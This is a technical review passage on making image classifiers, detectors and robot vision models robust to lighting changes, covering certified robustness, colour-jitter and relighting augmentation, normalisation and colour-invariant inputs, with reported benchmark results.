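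Brightness is simple to set up. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) gives the network one extra input, b, which the network adds to every pixel. A verification program checks whether any b between −β and β could change the answer. Contrast is harder because changing it multiplies the pixel values, and these programs typically handle only linear operations. The brightness range tested can also be very narrow. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) examines shifts of at most 1 or 2, presumably out of 255 levels.

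Randomised smoothing can cover much wider ranges. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, turned an ordinary classifier into one that decides by vote. For each image, they made many copies with random changes of brightness, classified every copy and took the most common answer. For brightness alone, the winning answer provably cannot change as long as the shift b satisfies

|b| < τ · z(p)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the random changes and p is the winner's share of the vote. z(p) is defined so that a share p of a bell curve lies below the point z(p) standard deviations above its mean.

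Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.2. To guarantee the answer for any shift up to 0.4, z(p) has to exceed 2, so the winner needs more than 97.7% of the vote. In the worst case, all the votes against it come from the brightest 2.3% of the copies, those brightened by more than 0.4. Brightening the original image by 0.4 brightens every copy by the same amount, so half of them pass that level. The winner still has half the vote, so any smaller shift leaves it with a majority.

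Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted an image as certified if the voting classifier labeled it correctly and the proof covered the whole range. They also searched for harmful settings for each of two classifiers, the voting one and an ordinary one that was 74.4% accurate on unaltered images.

| Range of changes | Voting classifier, certified | Voting classifier, under search | Ordinary classifier, under search |
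|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, both ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0% |

The proof gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and the search gives an upper limit. For brightness, the two limits differ by two images, so the voting classifier's worst-case accuracy on these photographs is known almost exactly. For brightness and contrast together, it lies between 61.4% and 68.4%.

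The guarantee is statistical, because Li and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 100,000 random copies of each image. They allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, which is far slower than the ordinary one.

Clipping is a bigger limitation. The formula that Li and colleagues use for these changes is

new value = eᵏ · (x + b)

where x is the old pixel value and k sets the contrast. It does not clip, so a white pixel brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.4. Such values may account for part of the ordinary classifier's collapse, and the proof does not extend to an edit or a camera that clips.

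A later method, *General Lipschitz* (2023), certified 62% accuracy over the same range of contrast factors (0.6 to 1.4) and brightness shifts (up to 0.4). It also certified 66% accuracy under gamma changes with exponents from 1 to 2.

### Why proofs rarely cover moving lights

Li and colleagues' proof for brightness works because brightening an image twice has the same effect as brightening it once by the total amount. Adding a random change to a deliberate one therefore only shifts the average of the random change. Rotation lacks this property because each rotation slightly blends neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues handled rotation by checking many angles and calculating how much the image could change between them. They certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

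The same approach could in principle work for a moving lamp, but it would require knowing how the image looks with the lamp in each position. A single photograph does not determine that, since many combinations of shape and paint can produce the same photograph. A program could render every position it needed from a full digital model of the scene, and the proof would then cover the digital scene. Shadows would still make the proof difficult. A pixel can go from bright to dark as a shadow's edge crosses it, so the proof has to allow for both values wherever the edge might fall.

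Another option is to learn the effect of light from photographs. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a generator on pictures of about 1,000 real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The generator takes an image and a short code and produces the same scene under different light. Limiting the size of the code then defines a range of lighting without an explicit equation.

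Wong and Kolter tested models that label the material at each point in an image. A model trained under one fixed light was 37.2% accurate on the varied photographs, and a search through the widest range of codes reduced this to 14.9%. Training against the search raised the worst-case accuracy to 35.4%. They also certified models by applying randomised smoothing to the codes. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes any real shadow it never learned to produce. *GSmooth* (2022) has a similar limitation, because it approximates a complicated image change with a neural network and proves its guarantee for that approximation.

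Recent proofs about three-dimensional scenes mostly concern moving cameras, and even that is hard. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on every pixel's colour when the camera in a digital scene shifts by, for example, 10 centimetres, but the limits become looser as the range of movement grows. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. It certified only 16% of the images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree, even though a runway is flat, which makes the effect of moving the camera unusually easy to describe mathematically.

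Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use words rather than pixel equations to describe a change to an image, then shift the model's internal features of the image towards that description. In one example, they shifted the features of a photograph of gyoza towards "triangular" and proved that the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way, then becomes "samosa". A description such as "in dim light" could work the same way, but the proof would apply to the shifted features, and a photograph taken in dim light might produce different ones.

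## Training models on altered lighting

In ordinary training, a program gives the model a labelled photograph, compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. With augmentation, the program first alters the photograph at random but keeps the label, so the model is trained to predict "mug" for both bright and dim copies of a photograph of a mug. The model learns to ignore the changes the program makes, which may differ from those a real lamp causes.

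### Colour jitter

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each training image. The table gives the arithmetic for a pixel value x between 0 and 1, taken from *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

| Edit | New value | Closest real change of light |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | b · x | A stronger or weaker lamp |
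| Contrast | c · x + (1 − c) · m | Haze or scattered light, if c is below 1 |
| Saturation | s · x + (1 − s) · g | White haze, in part, if s is below 1 |
| Hue | The colour moves around the colour wheel by h | None |

Here m is the average grey level of the whole image and g is the grey level of the pixel. The program clips results to the range from 0 to 1.

Although the hue edit resembles a change in the colour of the light, it rotates each pixel's hue instead of multiplying each colour channel by its own factor. Moving the brown pixel (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) a third of the way around the colour wheel gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.3), a bluish green, while a white wall stays white. A green lamp would tint both. None of the four edits moves a shadow or a highlight, or adds the noise of a dark photograph.

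With a brightness setting of 0.4, PyTorch's *ColorJitter* draws the brightness factor b uniformly between 0.6 and 1.4. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) uses this range for brightness, contrast and saturation, and shifts the hue by up to a tenth of the wheel in either direction. It applies the jitter to 80% of images and turns 20% grey. Under the simple gamma curve, brightness factors from 0.6 to 1.4 correspond to light between about a third and twice its original strength. The light on a street changes much more than this between noon and dusk, although auto exposure removes part of that difference.

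An older method dates from 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet. They first found the principal components of ImageNet's colours, which are the three directions in red-green-blue space along which pixels vary most, in order. For each training image, they then added the same random colour to every pixel:

new pixel = old pixel + α₁λ₁p₁ + α₂λ₂p₂ + α₃λ₃p₃

The vectors p₁ to p₃ are the components, λ₁ to λ₃ measure how much the pixels vary along each, and α₁ to α₃ are small random numbers. Krizhevsky and colleagues wanted the network to learn that an object's identity does not depend on the strength or colour of the light. The method lowered the error rate by more than one percentage point. Because it adds to pixel values, it strictly imitates an offset, such as scattered light, rather than a stronger lamp, which multiplies them.

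### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) combines several random edits in one image. It makes three altered versions of each photograph, applying one to three operations to each version, such as rotating it or reducing its number of tonal levels. It averages the three versions with random weights, then averages the result with the original. The averaging makes the picture less likely to become unrecognisable, as it can after a long chain of edits.

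The program makes two such mixtures of each photograph and trains the model with

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

L is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer y on the original. The model's label probabilities are p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the mixtures. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far these three sets lie from their average. Suppose there are only two labels and the model gives "mug" 90% on the original. JS is about 0.05 if the model gives "mug" 60% on both mixtures, about 0.18 if it gives 30% on both, and zero if all three sets agree.

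Hendrycks and colleagues left brightness, contrast and colour edits out of AugMix because ImageNet-C tests them. AugMix still reduced ResNet-50's corruption error from 79% to 58% for contrast and from 65% to 58% for brightness. Averaging shifted and rotated copies of a picture tends to reduce its contrast, so the training images may have resembled those in the contrast test. The gain for brightness depends on the baseline, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported an error of 57% for a ResNet-50 without AugMix, slightly lower than the 58% with it.

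Adding the penalty for disagreement reduced errors more than mixing alone. On a version of ImageNet-C made from the very small CIFAR-10 images, random chains of edits lowered one network's error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning applies the same idea without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a well-known version called SimCLR. The program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, usually by cropping, jittering the colours and blurring. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, z. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

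loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over every copy in the batch except i. The loss is small when the two copies of an image have similar features and the copies of other images have different ones. With 4,096 images in a batch, each copy has one partner and 8,190 others to differ from. If the two copies differ in brightness, the network has to produce similar features for both, so this trains feature invariance directly.

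Colour jitter was included mainly to block a shortcut, rather than to vary the lighting. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without jitter a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about shape. In Chen, Kornblith and colleagues' tests, raising the jitter's strength from one-eighth to full improved ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. For a network trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, presumably because such a network has less use for the shortcut.

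Blocking the shortcut also discards useful colour. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hue and saturation edits with changes that real lamps and daylight produce. The method picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, computes the colour of light an ideal glowing body emits at that temperature, and multiplies the red, green and blue channels by the matching factors. This multiplication is the light-colour change in the diagonal-offset model. Low temperatures give a reddish light, like a warm bulb, and high ones give a bluish light, like shade under a clear sky.

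Features learned without labels from small images gave 59.9% accuracy with ordinary jitter and 47.3% with Planckian jitter on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals. On flowers, Planckian jitter did better, with 42.8% against 30.0%. With larger images, Planckian jitter did better on textures (77.4% against 71.4%) but worse on flowers (90.3% against 93.2%), perhaps because a large picture of a flower shows enough of its shape to identify it.

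Joining the features of both networks gave the best results on every dataset but required running both. Zini and colleagues also changed the colour of the light in the test images. The network trained with Planckian jitter stayed accurate between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the one trained with ordinary jitter lost accuracy as the light moved away from white. Training with random hue shifts had evidently not made it robust to tinted light. But the test used the same kind of edit as the Planckian training, so it does not show how accurate either network would be under real lamps.

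### Digital edits against real captures

Baek and colleagues made a more direct comparison when they introduced ImageNet-ES, the collection of pictures photographed from a screen under different lamp and camera settings. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, continuing the training of an already trained network, on the 1,000 source pictures from the development half of the collection. Every run included random cropping, resizing and flipping. "Basic" edits added colour jitter and two edits that invert bright pixels or reduce the number of tonal levels. "Advanced" edits added AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a neural network whose internals have been randomly altered.

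In three of the runs, real captures from the development half replaced half of the training pictures. Captures too distorted to identify were left out. The last three columns give accuracy on the original test pictures, their digitally corrupted versions and real captures.

| Training images | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
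| With basic edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With basic and advanced edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With real captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With real captures and basic edits | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| With real captures, basic and advanced edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding the advanced edits to the basic ones raised accuracy on digital corruptions by 5.7 points and lowered it on real captures by 1.3. Adding real captures to the plainest training raised accuracy on real captures by 6.2 points and on digital corruptions by 0.8. Each addition mainly improved accuracy on the matching kind of test. A difference of about one point between two fine-tuning runs could be chance, so the table is weak evidence that AugMix and DeepAugment harm performance on real photographs and better evidence that they did not help here.

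The real captures also had an advantage because the test used the same screen, room and camera as training, although the pictures and camera settings were new. Part of the 6.2 points may come from the network adapting to this screen or this camera's colours. A test with a second camera could separate that from a general tolerance of lighting.

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the table, but extra training pictures could fully explain it. The ResNet-50 with "altered training images" in the earlier comparison, which was trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, averaged 61.4% on real captures across the 27 camera settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary version. According to Baek and colleagues, it was also trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the one used for the ordinary version. The extra pictures would have included many more kinds of real lighting.

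The two experiments also applied the edits for different lengths of time, one throughout the network's main training and the other only during fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures. That may be too few pictures to change how a network responds to light. AugMix and DeepAugment may therefore do little for real captures, or they may help when training is long enough. Training two networks from the start on the same pictures, one with the edits and one without, would settle the question.

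### When a model stops using colour

Robot experiments by Watanabe and colleagues show that augmentation can succeed on a benchmark but fail in use. They trained the robot model SmolVLA with very strong jitter, which shifted hues anywhere on the colour wheel, multiplied brightness by 0.2 to 3 and saturation by 0 to 4, and changed contrast and sharpness more mildly. They then tested the model in simulation under the most harmful spotlight from their search, under which the model trained without augmentation had scored zero on every group of tasks.

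| Task group | No augmentation, normal light | No augmentation, grey images | Full jitter, normal light | Full jitter, harmful spotlight | Full jitter, grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0% | 50.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

The spotlight hardly affected the model trained with full jitter. To find out why, Watanabe and colleagues tested that model and the one trained without augmentation on grey images. The model without augmentation failed almost completely, while the model with full jitter did about as well as it had in colour. The researchers concluded that the full-jitter model had learned to ignore colour and rely on shape and position, which is enough for these tasks because they rarely involve objects that differ only in colour.

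Tests on grey images alone can't prove that the model ignores colour when it is present. The colour jitter used in training included saturation factors near zero, so the model had already seen almost grey images, and success on them shows only that it can work without colour.

The stronger evidence comes from the real robot arm that had to pick up a red or a blue ball. Full jitter lowered its success rate under normal light from 78.8% to 48.8%. In 80 attempts, the model with full jitter succeeded 39 times and grasped the ball of the wrong colour 37 times, so its choice of colour was about as accurate as a coin toss. In simulation, only the grey images had revealed this problem.

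Watanabe and colleagues' remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps the same jitter but does not change hue. They also tried a harder task with red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates on the real robot.

| Training | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight | Red or pink, normal light | Red or pink, spotlight |
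|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8% | 21.3% | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| Full jitter | 48.8% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

ChromaGuard made the robot more reliable even under normal light. The tests used 80 attempts for red and blue and 40 for red and pink, so the margins of error are around ten points or more, but most of the differences are larger than that.

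The width of the brightness range also mattered. A version with LeRobot's default brightness and saturation ranges succeeded in only 45.0% of attempts under the spotlight. Its brightness factors, from 0.8 to 1.2, correspond to a 2.4-fold range of light under the simple gamma curve, compared with a nearly 400-fold range for factors from 0.2 to 3. With brightness and hue fixed and wide ranges for everything else, the success rate was 60.0%. Fixing saturation and hue gave 87.5%, barely different from fixing hue alone.

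It is less clear why training without hue changes should protect a robot from coloured spotlights, which do change hues. The cameras' automatic white balance was on and may have removed part of the tint. The real tests used only red, green and blue spotlights, so other colours might be more harmful.

ChromaGuard did not work for every model. With π0.5, a second robot model, success in choosing between red and blue under normal light was 47.5% without augmentation and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. All the failures with ChromaGuard came from grasping the wrong ball, so the model was again effectively guessing. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's original training had left it poor at telling colours apart. ChromaGuard can preserve that ability by leaving hue unchanged, but it doesn't teach it to a model that lacks it.

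### Training part of a model to recognise the light

Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid discarding information by representing lighting separately within the model's features. Their training images come from a simulated house. A program rendered the view from each of 102,197 camera positions under ten kinds of lighting, producing about a million images. Because the program uses the 3D shape of the house, shadows and reflections change with the light roughly as they would in a real room.

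The network, a ResNet-50, ends in 128 numbers. In the main version, 16 describe the lighting and 112 describe the content. The loss has two parts:

L = L_content + α · L_light

Both parts of the loss are contrastive. L_content pulls together views from nearly the same position under different lighting, so the content numbers should not depend on the lighting. L_light pulls together images with the same lighting, whatever they show, so the lighting numbers should not depend on the furniture. The constant α balances the two parts, and a value of 1 worked better than 0.5 or 2.

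Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on its features, using ImageNet and ExDark, a set of about 12,000 photographs taken in poor light. "Standard" is the same network trained with L_content alone.

| Features | ImageNet, objects | ExDark, objects | ExDark, type of lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.2% | 28.7% | 50.1% |
| Lighting and content together | 21.7% | 28.9% | 52.8% |
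| Content part only | 20.6% | 29.9% | 52.1% |
| Lighting part only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.6% |

Using both parts raised the score by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 2.7 points for naming the type of lighting on ExDark. The 0.2-point gain for naming objects on ExDark is within the margin of error. The content part alone did better on that task, at 29.9%, so leaving out the lighting numbers seems to have helped with dark photographs. A version in which some of the numbers represented both content and lighting reached 21.9% on ImageNet. Giving half of the numbers to lighting lowered the score to 19.4%, below standard training.

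The separation between lighting and content is far from complete. The content numbers, which should not depend on the light, predicted the type of lighting on ExDark almost as well as all the numbers together. This may be because certain types of lighting often occur in certain types of places, such as ceiling lamps in rooms.

The ImageNet scores are low because the network was trained only on images of one simulated house before the test. SimCLR, trained on ImageNet's own pictures, reaches 64.5% even with a short training run. A 1.5-point gain for a weak network may not carry over to a strong one. Neither test includes images of the same object under different lamps, so the experiment measures accuracy, not invariance. Prediction consistency would be the more relevant measure for a model whose output is meant to stay the same when the light changes.

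Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rendered lighting with simple edits of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma. The advantage of the two-part loss then shrank to about half a point, within the variation between runs. They think this happened because the edits imitate light poorly, which fits the ImageNet-ES results. In training with labels, however, the same edits gave a clear gain for the two-part design, from 42.3% to 43.5%.

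### Relit training images

Rendering is the most complete way to alter lighting, because the program can move a lamp anywhere and compute the shadows. The labels also stay correct automatically. But rendering needs a digital model of every scene, and a network trained on rendered rooms may do poorly on photographs. Training on varied lighting also does not guarantee invariance. Madan and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 randomly lit renderings of each object, and the networks still failed under lighting close to settings where they had been right.

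Image generators can relight real photographs without a digital model of the scene. Zhu and colleagues suggest them as a future source of training data and name IC-Light, a system built for relighting. The relit picture has to keep the object unchanged, or its label may become wrong, and its shading should match a light that could exist. Training with Wong and Kolter's generator, described earlier, more than doubled worst-case accuracy, but only for lighting that the generator could produce.

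General-purpose image generators have made little progress in producing physically accurate lighting. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 generators released over four years. They used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each lit by a flash from up to 24 directions. Every scene contained a grey ball, whose shading shows where the light comes from. They covered the ball in each photograph, asked the generator to paint a matte grey one in its place, and compared the direction of the light on the two balls.

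The most accurate generator was FLUX.1 Fill, from November 2024, with a median error of 11.4 degrees. None of the later generators did better, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 was off by 34.8 degrees, a larger error than that of two earlier versions in the same family. The number of parameters made no consistent difference to accuracy. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train generators to make attractive pictures, and that people rarely notice small errors in lighting.

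An error of 11.4 degrees can make a matte surface tilted 60 degrees away from the lamp up to about a third too dark or too bright. This may be harmless when training an object classifier, since slightly wrong shading doesn't change an object's label and augmentation is meant to add variety. It would matter more for a model that estimates shape or the position of the light. The benchmark tests how well a generator matches existing light when it adds an object. Relighting a whole photograph is a different task, and systems built for it may do better.

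The generators' bias towards light from the front is a more serious problem for training data. After leaving out the three worst generators, Giroux and colleagues found a median error of 11.5 degrees for light from the front, 20 to 23 degrees for light from the left or right, and 41.9 degrees for light from above and behind the object. Generators with this bias would tend to produce too few pictures with strong side light or back light, which make a face or a mug look least like its usual photograph.

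## Removing the effect of light before recognition

A model trained on altered images must learn which changes to ignore. The alternative is to remove the effect of lighting from the image before recognition, so that bright and dim photographs of a mug give the model nearly the same input.

### Normalisation

The simplest method, often called standardisation, replaces each pixel with

new value = (pixel − mean) / standard deviation

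where the mean and standard deviation come from the whole image. If a stronger lamp doubles every pixel, it also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, and the factor cancels. An offset raises every pixel and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels too. Clipping breaks this, as an image of three pixels shows:

| | Pixels | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
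| Original | 40, 80, 120 | 80 | 32.7 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Doubled | 80, 160, 240 | 160 | 65.3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Tripled, then clipped | 120, 240, 255 | 205 | 60.4 | −1.41, 0.58, 0.83 |

Tripling should have raised the last pixel to 360, but the file stores 255. The two steps between neighbouring pixels were equal in the original, but after clipping the second is one eighth the size of the first.

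Standardisation discards the average brightness and overall contrast, so a grey wall and a white wall with the same texture look alike afterwards, as do faint and bold versions of the same pattern.

Normalising an image by its overall mean and standard deviation fails when the light is uneven. Suppose a surface has stripes with values of 40, 80, 40 and 80, and a lamp doubles the light on the right half, giving 40, 80, 80 and 160. The normalised values are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61, so the pale stripe on the left now matches the dark stripe on the right. Local contrast normalisation avoids this by using the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's neighbourhood. If each half is its own neighbourhood, the values in both halves become −1 and 1.

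This requires choosing a neighbourhood size. If the neighbourhood is too large, uneven light remains, but if it is too small, the inside of a plain object contains almost nothing but noise, which the division magnifies.

*ALCN* (Rad, Roth and Lepetit, 2020) blurs an image by ten different amounts and takes a weighted sum of the results, using weights that a small network predicts separately for each part of the image. Some weights can be negative, so the method can subtract a local average. Because the right weights are not known in advance, Rad and colleagues trained the network jointly with an object detector and judged the weights by whether the detector gave the right answer. The network learned to use wider filters in darker images.

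They then trained detectors for three new objects, using 500,000 synthetic images made from a single photograph of each. They tested the detectors on 1,200 photographs per object, taken under very varied lighting. A score of 1 would mean finding every object with no false alarms.

| Normalisation | Plastic toy | Velvet object | Metal watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 0.347 | 0.432 | 0.807 |
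| Local, subtracting the mean only | 0.505 | 0.469 | Below 0.1 |
| Local, dividing by the deviation as well | 0.442 | 0.415 | Below 0.1 |
| Difference between two fixed blurs | 0.611 | 0.603 | 0.818 |
| Learned | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.947 |

On the plastic toy, standardisation and both local methods did worse than the best network found without normalisation, which scored 0.606. The learned method had an advantage because its normalising network had already trained on real photographs of other objects under 15 kinds of lighting. The method is meant to have this advantage, since one set of lighting photographs can serve for many objects.

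In another test, a network estimated the position and angle of a toy duck after training under a single light. In the four video sequences with the most difficult lighting, the network got no poses right without normalisation and 50% to 76% right with learned normalisation. For colour images, Rad and colleagues normalised only the lightness, so a tint from the lamp remains.

### Derivatives of the log image

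Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, which makes uneven light easier to remove. For a matte surface, a pixel's value in one colour channel is roughly the light e times the reflectance s, so

log(pixel) = log(e) + log(s)

The difference between two neighbouring pixels is then the change in log(e) plus the change in log(s). Suppose the light grows by 1% from one pixel to the next, while the albedo jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the edge of some lettering. The light contributes 0.01 to the difference and the lettering 1.39. A simple gamma curve multiplies both by the same constant, so the exact value of gamma doesn't matter.

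*Laplacian of Logarithm as Illuminant-Invariant Input Space* (Funt and Zhu, 2022) proposes giving networks the Laplacian of the image's logarithm instead of the ordinary image. For each pixel and colour channel, Funt and Zhu add up the logs of the four neighbours and subtract four times the pixel's own log. If the light grows by the same factor from each pixel to the next, its effect cancels completely.

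In principle, adding the differences back up recovers everything in the image except one constant per colour channel, provided the slopes at the border are known. These three constants contain the overall strength and colour of the light, but also the overall colour of the scene. Without them, a photograph filled by a plain red wall is identical to one filled by a plain blue wall.

Noise is a bigger practical problem. Noise that raises a stored value from 200 to 201 changes its log by 0.005, but noise that raises a value from 2 to 3 changes its log by 0.41. Offsets don't cancel either. Neighbouring pixels with values of 10 and 40 differ by a factor of four, but by a factor of only two after scattered light adds 20 to both.

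Funt and Zhu trained ResNet-50 on each kind of input. They changed the light in ImageNet pictures digitally, multiplying each colour channel by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 that was either constant or varied smoothly across the picture. They also used 2,700 pairs of real photographs, with one picture in each pair lit only by a flash and the other only by ambient light.

| Test images | Ordinary input, trained in the same light | Ordinary input, trained in other light | Log derivatives, trained in the same light | Log derivatives, trained in other light |
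|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, digital changes | 76.0% | 68.7% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Real scenes, ambient light | 76.3% | 67.7% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Real scenes, flash | 77.3% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 74.5% |

(In the ImageNet row, "the same light" means that the test pictures were unaltered.)

The digital changes are almost exactly the ones that the derivation cancels, so the near-perfect result in the first row is expected. The flash pairs are better evidence because shadows and highlights move between the two pictures. On these pairs, the loss fell from about 8.7 points to about 2.6. Funt and Zhu argue that shadows do limited harm because their edges are usually softer than the edges between colours, though a small, bright lamp can cast a shadow with a sharp edge.

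### CIConv and the choice of invariant

The log derivative is one of a family of colour invariants, which cancel different combinations of lighting changes. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, built five members of this family into a network layer called CIConv. Their starting point is a model of reflection that includes shine:

E = e · [ (1 − f)² · R + f ]

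E is the light that leaves the surface at a given wavelength, e is the light that arrives, R is the material's reflectance, and f is the fraction of arriving light that reflects off the surface without taking on its colour. If f is zero, the surface is matte and E = e · R.

The layer estimates three quantities at each pixel from its red, green and blue values. One is the intensity E. Another, E_λ, is roughly red minus blue, and the third, E_λλ, is roughly red and blue minus green. The layer then looks for places where these quantities, or ratios between them, change across the image. The version called W divides each change by the intensity. For the intensity itself this gives

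W_x = E_x / E

where E_x is the change in E from left to right. This is the derivative of log(E), so W is a close relative of Funt and Zhu's input. The version called C follows changes in the ratio E_λ / E instead. Shading multiplies both parts of that ratio by the same factor and so cancels, but an edge between black and white cancels as well.

The layer combines all the changes at a pixel into one edge strength and passes on only that number, so it also discards the colours on either side of an edge and which side was brighter.

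Before measuring changes, the layer blurs the image slightly. More blur removes more noise but also more fine detail. Lengyel and colleagues let training set the amount, and the value learned from daytime pictures was also the best at night. Finally, the layer takes the log of the squared edge strengths and standardises the result.

CODaN, a collection of day and night photographs of ten kinds of common object, was assembled to test the layer. ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 daytime pictures and tested on both day and night pictures. E is a plain edge detector that uses no ratio.

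| Input | Lighting effects cancelled | Information discarded, besides colour | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | None | None | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| E | None | Brightness of plain areas | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| W | Intensity | Brightness of plain areas | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| C | Intensity, shading | Edges between greys | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| N | Intensity, shading, light colour | Edges between greys | 77.4% | 52.0% |
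| H | Intensity, shading, highlights | Edges between greys or between shades of one hue | 75.2% | 50.5% |

Of the four invariants, W cancels the fewest effects and did best, which is another example of how a feature can be too invariant for its task. Lengyel and colleagues explain that C, N and H miss edges with little colour and amplify noise in dark areas, whereas W finds weak and colourless edges.

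All of this training used colour jitter. Without it, the ordinary network scored 36.0% at night and W scored 53.6%, still higher than the ordinary network with jitter. Standardising each image gave 63.4% by day and 42.2% at night. The little information that standardisation removes can hardly explain the 17-point loss by day, so the network probably also trained badly on standardised images.

W's closest rival was adapted batch normalisation, with 79.7% by day and 55.6% at night. Many networks normalise their internal features with means and standard deviations stored during training, and the adapted version recomputes these from each batch of test pictures. It needs large batches with an even mix of categories, whereas W works on a single photograph. It also doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Baek and colleagues applied three methods of this type to ResNet-18 under auto exposure. On ImageNet-ES,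 whose pictures were photographed from a screen, accuracy fell from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the prints of ImageNet-ES Diverse it rose, but only from 13.1% to at most 20.0%.

CODaN's day and night pictures show different objects, so the test measures accuracy in the dark rather than whether the answer stays the same when the light changes. Researchers still use it, and *From Enhancement to Understanding* (2025) repeats the set-up with a ResNet-18 trained on the daytime pictures. W scores 59.7% on the night pictures, far below its daytime score. Most of this gap may come from noise, lamps in the picture and differences between the two sets of objects, none of which a ratio can cancel.

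### Detectors for dark scenes

Brightening a night image before running a detector on it often fails to help. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) notes that brightening has brought detectors limited benefit and has sometimes harmed their performance. Developers usually design brightening methods to make images look good to people, and smoothing away noise can also remove the faint edges a detector needs.

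Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, introduced YOLA, which adds invariant features to the image instead of brightening it. It builds on a ratio between two colour channels at two neighbouring pixels:

M = (R₁ · B₂) / (R₂ · B₁)

Suppose the red and blue values are (80, 40) at the first pixel and (60, 60) at the second. M is then 80 × 60 / (60 × 40) = 2. If shading halves the light at the first pixel, its values become (40, 20) and M is still 2. If a redder lamp doubles the red values at both pixels, M is again 2. M is therefore unaffected by shading or by the strength and colour of the light, provided the surface is matte and both pixels receive light of the same colour.

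The ratio M does not contradict the theorem that no function of one image can be both invariant and discriminative, because the proof gives each pixel a single brightness and M compares colours. On an object painted only in shades of grey, M is 1 everywhere, so it contains no information about the object, and black lettering on a white mug disappears.

YOLA replaces this fixed ratio with small filters that it learns during training. It applies each filter to the logs of two colour channels and subtracts one result from the other. The weights in each filter sum to zero, so a light that is constant across the filter cancels. YOLA then merges these features with the original image. This restores the grey lettering but also the lighting, so the detector as a whole is not invariant.

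Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the TOOD detector on ExDark, the collection of photographs taken in poor light, and measured mean average precision, a score that falls with missed objects and false alarms. The score rose from 72.5 to 73.8 with the fixed ratio and to 75.2 with the full method. The learned filters still reached 74.7 without the rule that the weights add up to zero, so that rule, which guarantees the cancellation, added only 0.5. YOLA also improved detection in well-lit photographs, from 41.7 to 42.3 on a stricter score, so some of its benefit may come from extra useful features and not from invariance to light.

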